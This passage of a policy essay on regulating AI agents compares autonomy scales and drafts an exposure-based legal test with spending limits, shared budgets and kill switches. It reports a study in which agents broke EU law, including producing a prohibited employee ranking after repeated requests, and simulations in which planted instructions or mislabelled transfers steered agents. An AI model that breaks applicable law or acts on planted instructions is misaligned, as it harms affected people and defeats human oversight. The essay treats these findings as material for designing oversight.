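It is unclear whether authorities have enough staff. Shortly before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Office had about 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If the clinic's agent runs on another company's model, supervision would generally fall to a Belgian authority instead. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that enforcement depends on member states giving their authorities adequate resources.

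People also disagree about the AI Office's powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, said that it cannot restrict a model's access to the EU market and can at most impose fines. That seems too pessimistic, since Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell also argued that a restriction may achieve little if people can still obtain the model online, and that objection is harder to answer.

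Agents may also break laws that plainly apply to them. In a study by the research group Aithos, reported in Newswav's *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, followed EU law in 54% of scenarios and the worst in 7%. In one scenario, a user needed three attempts to get a model to produce a prohibited ranking of employees by how likely they were to leave. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.7, and test scenarios cannot measure how often agents break the law in ordinary offices. But if repeated requests can get an agent to produce a prohibited ranking, a clear definition will not prevent it unless someone checks what the agent does.

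## Scales for rating the autonomy of AI agents

Most legal tests of autonomy are yes-or-no. Researchers, companies and governments have also proposed scales that grade AI agents by degree, usually from 1 to 5. A lawmaker could use one of these scales to require, say, a trained supervisor for every agent at Level 4 or above. The choice of scale would heavily affect which agents the rule covered, because one scale may be based on the user's role and another on what a company permits.

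### The user's role and the developer's liability

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by what it leaves for its user to do. Their examples date from June 2025.

| Level and user's role | Division of work | Control the user must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | Calling on the agent or approving its actions | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2, collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Taking over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
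| L3, consultant | The agent leads but asks for expertise and preferences | Giving detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4, approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approving actions and choosing which ones need approval | Devin, a programming agent |
| L5, observer | The agent does everything | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

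A "user" here is whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so the approver at L4 may be another agent. A law on human oversight would need a narrower definition.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think tank's policy brief by Soder, Smakman and colleagues, uses five levels to help decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. The level depends on how broad the agent's functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. The brief, which grew out of a 2024 workshop paper, borrows its reasoning from Britain's law on automated vehicles. At Levels 1 to 3, the user is still in charge and would usually be liable. At Levels 4 and 5, more of the liability would pass to developers. (The brief's own summary starts this shift at Level 3.)

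Britain requires a self-driving car to be authorised before its user may stop watching the road, but AI agents have no equivalent authorisation. Interface therefore wants users to keep some responsibility even at Level 5, since people who expected to have none might deploy agents carelessly. It also hopes developers will add approval steps and other controls to keep their agents at lower autonomy levels.

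That incentive could backfire, because a developer could add an approval request that hardly anyone reads. Interface partly anticipates this, since it also wants developers to provide safeguards for when human oversight is likely to fail.

### Permission and certificates

A company can also decide how much autonomy to allow an agent, much as it limits what a new employee may sign. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates capability from C1 to C5 and permission, or "allowed autonomy", from A1 to A5:

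- **A1:** the agent performs a single task when a person calls on it.
- **A2:** it gives advice, and people carry out any action.
- **A3:** it carries out multi-step work under supervision.
- **A4:** it pursues a goal within fixed constraints, without supervision of each step.
- **A5:** it makes and carries out decisions under policies that people set beforehand.

An agent's capability sets the highest autonomy level it can receive. Assessors then lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the lowest level, the company redesigns the system or does not use it.

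One of ExxonMobil's systems can find gaps in drilling data, diagnose the cause and start a repair. It can work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. ExxonMobil restricts it to advice, at A2, because a wrong equipment decision is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

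Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent will not exceed the claimed level. The body would then run its own private tests. The developer would need to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database.

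An autonomy certificate would describe how an agent behaves towards its user, which is only part of what a regulator needs to know. For example, an L3 agent that consults its user about everything may still give dangerous advice.

### Long unsupervised work and dangerous work

The main objection to rating autonomy with a single number is that the number does not distinguish working alone for a long time from doing something dangerous. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) contrasts two agents. One continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal dashboard without supervision, but cannot change any official record. The other updates a database or sends a formal notice, but only when a person triggers each step. A law that required supervisors only for highly autonomous agents would cover the agent that posts summaries but not the one that sends formal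 notices.

Their solution is to add a separate five-level scale for "agency", meaning what a system can perceive and affect. At the lowest level, an agent can only work with text someone gives it. An agent at L3 can read outside sources, at L4 it can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts, and at L5 it can take actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. Human approval does not change the agency level, because a payment to the wrong account is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it.

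Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each agent a profile with four grades, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Nature* published a version of this framework in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. In the 2025 version, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy grade (A.3) as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools. But Claude's efficacy grade is E.3, while AlphaGo's is only E.1 because it can't affect anything outside the game. A Waymo car gets a 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, but its generality is lower than Claude's because it only drives.

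The efficacy grade combines how much an agent can change with whether its environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the world only through people. Software that deletes a company's live database fits none of these categories well, because the database is real, the software touches no physical object, and no person has to carry out the deletion. A law that used this grade would need another category for live digital systems.

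A single number still has advantages. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, have to apply these frameworks, and that people may ignore one that is too complicated. Four grades also leave open which of them should trigger a duty. But a law could avoid both problems by asking separately whether the agent can act without a person's approval and how much harm the action could do.

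The OECD has so far not used levels of autonomy. Its paper of 13 February 2026, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compares existing definitions and maps their common features to the OECD's definition of an AI system. The paper distinguishes an "AI agent", which perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, from "agentic AI", which generally means several coordinated agents that divide up complex work and pursue it over longer periods. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a commentary on the paper, the OECD suggests that later typologies could separate systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact.

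### Singapore's framework

Singapore's official guidance on AI agents includes levels of human involvement. The government launched the framework on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's press release *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and was updated in June. It advises organisations that deploy agents and does not create legal duties.

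IMDA, Singapore's digital media regulator, cites Feng and colleagues but uses four levels of autonomy instead of five. At the lowest level, the agent proposes actions and a human approves each one. At the second, the human and agent collaborate; at the third, the human approves only critical steps; and at the fourth, the human only observes. Autonomy also depends on the agent's instructions. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one that uses its own judgement, even if nobody is watching either.

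The framework distinguishes autonomy from "action-space", which is what an agent's tools and permissions allow it to do. It lists greater autonomy as a factor that makes errors more likely, and irreversibility as one that makes them more harmful. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making payments. It also advises organisations to monitor how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond, which could help reveal approval given without real review.

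In one of the framework's case studies, the automation company Dayos graded tasks instead of agents. It scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, its agent works without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

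Even this careful scheme depends on what counts as reversible. Dayos puts access requests in the group with the least oversight because it can correct errors later. But if the agent gives someone access to the wrong folder, withdrawing the access does not undo the disclosure of anything that person has already read.

### One coding agent in two settings

Suppose an online shop gives a coding agent a bug report. The agent plans a fix, edits the code, tests it and can publish the result to the live website, including changes to the customer database. In one setting, a programmer must approve every command. In another, she has switched approval off and can only read the log or stop the agent.

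| Scale | Approval of every command | Approval switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Probably L4, because the agent plans the work and she only approves it | L5 |
| Interface | Probably Level 3, with the programmer in charge | Level 4 or 5, with more liability for the developer |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | A4 |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy L4, agency L5 | Autonomy L5, agency L5 |
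| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy about A.2, efficacy about E.3 | Autonomy about A.4, efficacy about E.3 |
| IMDA | Lowest of four grades, large action-space | Highest of four grades, large action-space |
| OECD | AI agent | AI agent |

Some of these ratings are debatable, but every scale with levels rates an agent as more autonomous when approval is switched off. On the scales that also measure what an agent can affect, that measurement stays the same.

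Feng and colleagues' scale and Singapore's differ most on the agent that needs approval for everything. It is near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale but at the bottom of Singapore's, although Singapore adapted its grades from theirs. Feng and colleagues consider who plans the work, while Singapore's grade depends on how often a human must approve. The agent could arguably be L1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because they list approval before each action among the controls there, but at L1 the user is also supposed to do the planning. A law that required a trained supervisor "at the second-highest level or above" would therefore cover this agent under Feng and colleagues' scale and exempt it under Singapore's.

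The result also changes if the agent can save code to the company's repository but cannot publish it. A repository keeps earlier versions, so Zheng and colleagues count such changes as reversible. The agent could then stay at A3 with approval switched off, as long as the programmer still supervised its work. This is sensible for an ordinary bug fix, but less so if the repository is public and the agent saves a file containing a password, because someone may copy the password before the programmer restores the earlier version.

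None of the scales has a separate grade for nominal approval, so the agent stays at the lower level even if the programmer approves its commands without reading them. Feng and colleagues recognise a similar problem in companies' safety tests. An agent that can earn money by itself may look more dangerous than one that needs a user's approval to do so, but the risks are similar if the user approves with a simple click.

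### What a law would need from a scale

A law could use one of these scales only if two inspectors examining the same agent would assign it the same level. Phrases such as "consequential actions" and "critical determinations" leave too much room for disagreement. An inspector could more easily check whether the agent can send a payment, publish code or delete a file without a person's command, and then check the log for how often it does.

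*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a more technical measurement, which would use a model's internal representations to assess how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Regulators could then set limits for particular fields. Such a test might reveal a dangerous tendency before the agent acted on it. But an inspector would need access to the model's internals, and the test could miss risks from tools and passwords that a customer adds later.

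Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation" that tests behaviour instead. The assessor sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a group of tasks without help. If the agent passes, it is rated L5. If it fails, a user starts approving or rejecting its actions, then gives more help in each round until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test has a serious weakness as a legal trigger because it partly measures competence. Suppose a developer designs an agent to run all night without supervision, but it fails half its tasks. The test would give it a low autonomy level because it needs a lot of help to succeed, even though customers will run it without help. The law might then require less supervision for an unreliable agent than for a reliable one. Measuring competence also conflicts with Feng and colleagues' own framework, which separates autonomy from capability.

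A law must also state what the level applies to. Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system, because agents working together can do things that none of them can do alone. In ExxonMobil's data system, each component is only C3, but the combined system is C4. Dayos instead assigns levels to types of request, so one agent can have several levels at once, as a car can.

A scale also needs a rule for agents that are more autonomous in some actions than in others. The shop's agent might ask before it publishes code but email customers without asking. Averaging the two would suggest moderate autonomy and obscure the unsupervised emails. If the law applied the higher level to the whole agent, the programmer might have to supervise harmless tests as closely as messages to customers. Rating each kind of action separately would be fairer but would make more work for the assessor. A certificate would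 also have to cover the most autonomous setting the user can select.

Who assigns an agent's autonomy level affects how far the rating can be trusted. Under the ExxonMobil and Singapore frameworks, the organisation that wants to use the agent decides how much autonomy is acceptable. It knows its operations well, but if a higher level brought expensive legal duties, it would have a reason to choose a lower one. Under Interface's proposal, a court could consider the level after someone had been harmed, which is useful for compensation but too late for supervision to prevent the harm. An outside certifier could act earlier and more independently, but it would have to keep up with developers who change an agent's model or tools every few weeks. Feng and colleagues would allow faster renewal of certificates after minor updates, so someone would also have to decide which updates are minor.

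## A functional definition, drafted and tested

Lawmakers could decide whether someone must supervise an agent by asking how much harm it could do before a person effectively intervened, without having to rate its autonomy. This definition would be functional because it depends on what a system does and what people can do about it, regardless of its technology, label or marketing.

Most of the parts already exist in other laws.

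| Part of the definition | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Power to cause outside effects | The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, and the US market access rule, under which access to an exchange triggers the duty |
| What can happen between two effective interventions | Britain's test of whether anyone is monitoring a car in order to intervene immediately, and California's requirements for a reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority |
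| Operating limits on types of action, time, money, systems reached and delegation | The operational design domain of driverless cars, the UN draft's limits on weapons, and EU trading rules on order limits and bought-in algorithms |
| Reversibility | Article 7 of the EU AI Act |
| Assessment of the system as configured in use | Britain's definition of autonomous travel, which describes a vehicle at a given moment |

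Article 7 sets out what the European Commission must consider before it changes the list of high-risk uses. One criterion is how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

### The draft

The draft below is an illustration. No legislature has proposed it, and the amounts are placeholders.

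1. This law covers an automated system that can determine whether, when or how to take an action with effects outside itself, if in 24 hours without human intervention it could cause other people losses of more than €1,000, or could seriously harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. A system's exposure is the largest loss it could cause other people between two effective interventions. Its user must keep the exposure within any maximum in the schedule, and carry out the other duties listed there.
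3. An intervention is effective only if a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change or stop the system's actions.
4. Limits on the system's types of action, running time, spending, access to other systems and delegation count only if the system cannot exceed or change them.
5. A loss counts unless someone can fully reverse it before it harms the person affected. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as reversible.
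6. The assessment covers the system as configured in use, with every permission it holds, together with any other system that works on the same task or draws on the same account.

The words "whether, when or how" follow EU trading law, where one parameter set by software is enough to meet the definition. A company therefore cannot avoid being covered by the draft by adding a confirmation button. Clause 1 counts only losses to other people, because the law has less reason to protect a company from losing its own money.

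Clause 1 does not take supervision into account, so a company cannot escape the law by hiring a supervisor. The draft uses two figures. Daily exposure, calculated as if nobody intervenes, determines whether the law applies and which duties follow. Actual exposure, which includes the effect of real interventions, shows whether the user has done enough.

### Measuring exposure

Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI agent to decide refund requests and takes the refund money from independent sellers' balances. The agent makes 200 refunds an hour. The payment system rejects any refund above €50, and an employee checks the results every four hours. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists refunds among the ordinary work of customer service agents and does not treat these agents as high-risk unless they contribute to decisions on matters such as credit.

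A simple measure of exposure is:

**actions per hour × largest loss per action × hours until someone can effectively stop the system**

For the refund agent, this is 200 × €50 × 4, or €40,000. If the agent must instead stop after every 20 refunds until an employee approves its work, the exposure falls to 20 × €50, or €1,000. The agent is no more accurate, but a fault can now cost the sellers only a fortieth as much before someone can notice it. The daily exposure is €240,000 in both cases.

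European payment rules already limit exposure in a similar way. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lets banks allow contactless payments of up to €50 each without strong authentication, such as a card and PIN. The payments since the last authentication must either total no more than €150 or number no more than five. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that only one of these limits has to apply. A thief with a stolen card could therefore spend up to €150 or €250, depending on the bank's choice, before needing the PIN.

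The measure gives an upper limit on losses rather than a forecast of them. If 1% of the refunds were wrong, the sellers would lose at most €400 in four hours. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a formula for expected harm that multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how much the action can reach. The formula is a better guide to a company's expected losses, but a poor legal trigger, because the company would have to estimate the probability and would benefit from a low estimate.

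Errors may also come all at once. A fraudster who finds a phrase that makes the agent grant one refund can use it to get the next 799. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) analysed public test records in which many agents encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action in response.

The hours in the formula are hard to measure because the employee's check ends the interval only if it would reveal the fault. If she looks at the total paid out and misses a pattern of false claims, the agent runs until the next check and the exposure doubles to €80,000. A stop button shortens the interval only if someone notices the fault before the next check.

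Some actions also have no maximum loss. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 AI systems for trading options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price, and found that 13 could take on an unlimited loss. Two of those 13 required the customer to approve every order. Approval let the customer refuse an order but did not limit the loss from an approved one, so a law would need to require a limit as well.

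### Eighteen seconds per refund

An employee who had to approve 200 refunds an hour separately would have 18 seconds for each, without breaks, so requiring approval may not reduce the exposure to almost nothing.

Eighteen seconds may be enough to confirm that a warehouse has scanned a returned parcel, but not to read a customer's complaint, compare two photographs and look up the seller's reply. For disputes that require all this, the approval would probably not be effective under clause 3. The agent's actual exposure would then run until the next effective check, perhaps four hours later, and would again be €40,000.

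At 200 refunds an hour, a batch of 20 arrives every six minutes, which gives the employee 18 seconds per refund, the same as if she reviewed them one at a time. Batching lets her divide that time unevenly. She could spend a minute and a half on each of the three strangest refunds and look at the other 17 only as a group, which might reveal that nine of them went to the same address. The €1,000 figure is therefore valid only if this kind of review would catch the faults that matter. If she needed two minutes for every refund, the marketplace would need seven employees to keep up.

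Reviewing only the large refunds would take less staff time. Suppose the agent can pay up to €20 by itself, and one request in ten is for more. The employee then has 20 cases an hour and three minutes for each. The other 180 refunds each hour can still add up to €14,400 in four hours, so the marketplace also needs a limit on the running total.

For agents that deal with customers, *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends a ceiling on each action and another on the total over a set period. People outside the team that owns the agent would review both ceilings. A ceiling also works when the agent is confidently wrong, unlike a rule that sends a case to a person only when the agent is unsure.

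A simulated refund agent gives some idea of how much a running limit can reduce losses. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the agent caused an average loss of $302 without restrictions and $287 with a fixed cap. A risk budget that left it slightly more freedom than the cap reduced the loss to $147, and a much tighter one reduced it to $42. The simulation also penalized the agent for wrongly refusing refunds. The draft should penalize wrongful refusals too, because otherwise the marketplace could reduce its exposure to zero by having the agent refuse every refund.

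### Duties that rise with exposure

The schedule to the draft could look like this:

| Daily exposure | Duties |
|---|---|
| Up to €1,000 | None |
| €1,000 to €10,000 | Log every action |
| €10,000 to €100,000 | Also limit each action and the running total, and appoint someone able to stop the system |
| Over €100,000, or without a maximum | Also obtain a person's approval to continue before actual exposure passes €5,000 |
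| Possible serious harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | All of the above, with approval before each action that could cause such harm, unless another law sets suitable safeguards |

The refund agent falls into the fourth row. With a check every four hours, it exceeds the €5,000 maximum, and with an effective review after every 20 refunds, it complies easily. The marketplace could also set the payment system to block further refunds once the agent has paid out €5,000 since the last review. If the average refund is €20, the agent could then make 250 refunds between reviews instead of 20.

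The schedule puts limits before stopping because stopping often comes too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic kill switch. Mohammadi simulated a switch that halted a group of agents once their losses reached a limit. Losses ended 3% above the limit when the switch detected them immediately, but reached more than twice the limit when detection was delayed.

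The 2026 Singapore Consensus also supports graduated oversight. Over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, academics and government institutes, worked on the document. Its companion report on the risks of AI agents recommends human decisions at defined points, with more oversight for actions that are riskier, more sensitive or harder to reverse. People might approve actions beforehand, monitor the agent, review actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. If something goes wrong, responses can range from slowing the agent down to shutting it off, using controls it cannot tamper with.

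The Consensus does not need thresholds because it sets research priorities and describes good practice, but a law needs them because a company has to know whether €40,000 is too much.

More substantially, the Consensus would let an agent earn more freedom through reliable performance, while the draft ignores the agent's record. The Consensus has a good argument, because after a million correct refunds, constant approvals waste time and are likely to become a formality. But the record comes from one combination of model, tools and customers, so it is weaker evidence after the provider replaces the model or fraudsters learn how the agent works. The draft could let a regulator raise the €5,000 maximum for an agent with a good record and return it to its original level after a major change. The limits on single refunds would stay in place.

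The draft is also stricter about who can intervene, because clause 3 requires a person. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, however, an automatic classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did, which is a reason to doubt this requirement. A sensible amendment would let a company screen actions with an independent classifier, so that reviewers could concentrate on the ones it flagged. The classifier should not replace the spending limits, because if it misses one kind of fraud, it may miss it every time.

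### Who has to do what

The draft places its main duty on the user, but the marketplace did not train the model, build the agent or write the payment software. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that rules aimed only at users make them liable for risks that they can neither understand nor control. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but also take account of each supplier's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. For the refund agent, that could mean the following:

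| Party | What it controls | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and general tendencies | Test whether the model exceeds its instructions, disclose known weaknesses and announce changes |
| System provider | The agent's tools, default settings and screens | Build logs, limits and a stop control that the agent cannot alter, and start customers on cautious settings |
| Deployer (the marketplace) | The task, the limits chosen and the staff | Calculate exposure, set limits and give reviewers enough time and authority |
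| Gatekeeper (the payment company) | Access to the money | Enforce the agent's limits and cut off its access on request |

One company may have several of these roles. If the marketplace built its own agent on someone else's model, it would have the duties of both provider and deployer.

The gatekeeper is the least familiar of the four, and its duty is modelled on the US market access rule. A payment company can enforce a total limit of €5,000 even if the agent is faulty, its provider is careless and the marketplace's only reviewer is unavailable. It doesn't need to know how the agent works, but it does need to know which payments come from the agent, so the agent should have its own login instead of using an employee's.

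Payment companies could reasonably object to policing their customers' software, and they cannot tell a deserved refund from an undeserved one. They should therefore only have to enforce the limit the marketplace chose, not judge individual refunds. Even this would be harder for a small mailbox host than for a bank, because banks already have systems for checking transactions and an email has no price.

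Suppose the model developer releases an update that makes the agent accept almost any complaint, and the sellers lose €4,000 before a reviewer notices. If the developer announced the update and the marketplace installed it without testing, the marketplace should bear most of the responsibility. If the developer changed the model without telling anyone, the marketplace had no reason to test again. The limit kept the loss below €5,000 in both cases, so the sellers did not depend on the companies agreeing who was at fault.

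Duties on suppliers also have drawbacks. Reed and colleagues warn that a model developer could face overlapping and contradictory rules from every country and sector where customers use its model. They also expect some governments to object when other countries regulate their companies. The draft gives the developer the same duties for every use, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

### Four test cases

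A thermostat determines when to heat a flat, so it has effects outside itself. If a fault left a 10-kilowatt heater running all day, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tenant would lose €24, far below €1,000. But a literal reading of clause 1 still covers the thermostat, because a frail tenant could come to serious harm if the heating failed on a freezing night. The draft needs an exception for devices where the people affected by a failure would normally notice it and could correct it. The exception should not cover the thermostat of an unattended vaccine store, where a failure might go unnoticed until someone uses the spoiled vaccines.

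A spam filter moves suspicious messages to a folder where the recipient can still find them. Most of its mistakes are reversible, but it might hide a message about the sale of a house until the deadline has passed. If "largest loss" means the worst loss imaginable, the definition covers nearly every program that handles email. Mohammadi's method would help because it rates an action by a high but not extreme point in the range of likely losses, such as the 95th percentile. For an ordinary message, this would be close to zero.

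Even at one cent per message, hiding one message in each of the ten million mailboxes a filter serves would cost €100,000, but requiring a person to approve the filter's decisions would be absurd. It would be better to assess each mailbox separately and treat the release of a new version as one action by the email company. An engineer could then approve the release for a small group of users first and stop it if people complained.

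**A research assistant that only writes text.** The assistant reads a fixed set of documents for ten hours and writes a report. It takes no action outside itself, so the draft does not cover it, however long it works alone. Safin and Balta similarly consider high autonomy workable even under strict rules if an agent cannot change any official record. An assessor would have to check that the assistant can do nothing else. If it can search the web, it might disclose a client's secret in a search query. If another program reads the report and carries out its recommendations, clause 6 counts the two programs together because they work on the same task.

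The exclusion is a weakness when people rely heavily on the text that software produces. The draft would not cover software that only lists proposed military targets, yet an officer who approves the list without checking it can cause enormous harm. Rules on advice, such as the American test of whether a doctor can independently review a recommendation, are better suited to such software.

**A team of agents.** Suppose the marketplace divides the refunds among four agents, each making 50 an hour. Each has an exposure of €10,000 over four hours, but clause 6 combines them, so the total is still €40,000. If one agent passes work to a fifth, the fifth should not receive a new budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which a subordinate agent inherits the budget already used and can only narrow its own powers. If the first agent has spent €3,000 of its €5,000, its subordinate can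 spend at most €2,000. One agent's approval of another's work would not count as an intervention, because clause 3 requires a person.

Mohammadi's main simulation shows why the shared total matters. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate $250,000 of risk in a day. When a price alert gave them all a reason to buy, every order passed its individual check, but together the agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4. With a shared budget, they never exceeded the limit, but the budget blocked most orders during the rush and some legitimate ones afterwards.

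The draft would not count agents from unrelated companies together. If fifty companies' agents all reacted to the same alert, each company could comply while their combined orders disrupted the market. Only an exchange or a regulator could see the combined orders.

### Splitting the work

Companies and attackers could try to stay below the thresholds by dividing large actions into small ones. A running total is a good defence against this. In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small payments. Checks on individual payments let the full amount through, but a shared budget allowed only $459,000, no matter how small the payments were.

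Splitting work over time is harder to prevent. If the limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend €5,000 at 23:59 and another €5,000 two minutes later. The draft avoids this by counting from the last effective intervention, not from a fixed hour. A company could also divide its agents among subsidiaries with separate accounts. Clause 6 covers the agents if they work on the same task, but the company would argue that refunds for shoes and refunds for coats are different tasks. A regulator would need access to several subsidiaries' records to show otherwise.

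Even a budget with a good total can fail if an action is described dishonestly. When Mohammadi had attackers label final transfers as refundable, the budget failed in 77% of runs. The payment company should therefore determine whether a payment is reversible, since the agent and the marketplace both gain from calling it reversible.

### Harms without a price

If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, that person may lose a career, and if it reveals a patient's records, the patient cannot make other people forget them. Multiplying such harms by an hourly rate gives a mostly arbitrary figure, even though it looks precise. Mohammadi accepts that data exposure, interrupted services and damaged reputations may need separate budgets because they are hard to convert into money.

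The draft takes these harms out of the euro calculation and requires approval before each action that could seriously harm someone's rights. A company could still measure how many people the agent might affect before someone intervened, without assigning a euro value to each harm. If an agent rejects 35 applicants in the minute before someone intervenes, the figure is 35. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* instead has each institution score actions such as account suspensions on its own severity scale. That works inside a bank, but a law could not let each company decide how serious its own mistakes were.

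People would still disagree about which harms belong on the list. Suspending a seller's account for a day may inconvenience one seller but ruin another's Christmas trade. Under the draft, though, they would be disagreeing about a particular kind of action, which is easier to settle than whether the agent is autonomous.

### Too many systems and too much paperwork

Payroll software can send out €500,000 in a minute, but few people would call it an AI agent. The draft would exempt it if people had set each salary and payment date, because the software would then determine nothing. The draft would cover it if it calculated bonuses by itself. Covering it is defensible because even software that follows fixed instructions can cause large losses, as when Knight Capital lost $460 million. Most companies already log and limit payroll payments, so the draft would add little to their work.

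A more general worry is that a law of this kind would make people check everything. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Henri Sirkkavaara argues for recording a decision on every significant action an agent attempts. Remy Wehrung replies that this could become a system of permanent prior authorisation, and that regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every keystroke. Sirkkavaara, who promotes his own software for the purpose, answers that banks score every transaction automatically and send only a few to a person. The draft is closer to this last position because it requires approval only at high exposure, and even there many refunds go through between reviews.

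Supervision can still cost more than it saves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a result that Gordon and Loeb derived for information security, under which the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. If 1% of the marketplace's refunds are wrong, the expected loss is at most €100 an hour, which would justify spending no more than €37 an hour on controls. Seven reviewers at €20 an hour each would cost €140 an hour. A spending limit and a review of unusual cases would be much better value. The 37% is only a rough guide, because a company budgeting for its own protection may ignore what the sellers lose.

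Small firms can avoid most of the cost by giving their agents less power. Suppose a letting agency with two employees uses an agent to deduct repair costs from tenants' deposits. If the bank blocks the agent's deductions beyond €900 a day, the agent's daily exposure is €900 and the draft imposes no duties on the firm. The owner can handle larger deductions personally. This works only if the system provider and the bank offer such limits as a standard setting, because the firm cannot build them itself.

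### Keeping sector rules and lists of purposes

Even a well-drafted general test would be worse than existing law for some machines. A car's exposure in euros per hour is a poor guide to whether its driver can safely look away, and surgical tools do not need spending limits. Sector regulators also know which failures are common and have years of accident reports to learn from.

Lists of purposes have a different advantage, which is predictability. A company that sells recruitment software knows before the first sale that the EU AI Act will require human oversight. Under the draft, it wouldn't know until a customer had chosen the settings and permissions. The same product might be covered in one office and exempt in another, and a customer could change whether it was covered by raising a limit. Any test based on how people actually use a system will have this problem.

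The European Commission can also update the Act's list without a new law. Under *Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), however, any new use must fall within an area already on the list and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Refunds are in none of those areas, and the sellers' losses are mainly financial, so the Commission probably could not add the refund agent, even after a serious incident.

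The draft would work best as a fallback, applying only where no other law requires effective supervision of the same action. Cars, trading firms and recruitment software would therefore keep their present rules. The refund agent would gain a supervisor, and so would an office assistant that began ranking job applicants even though its provider had excluded that use. Companies could then dispute whether the fallback applied to them. A marketplace might claim that its general duties under payment or consumer law already amounted to supervision, and a court would have to decide whether those duties gave anyone a real chance to stop the agent.
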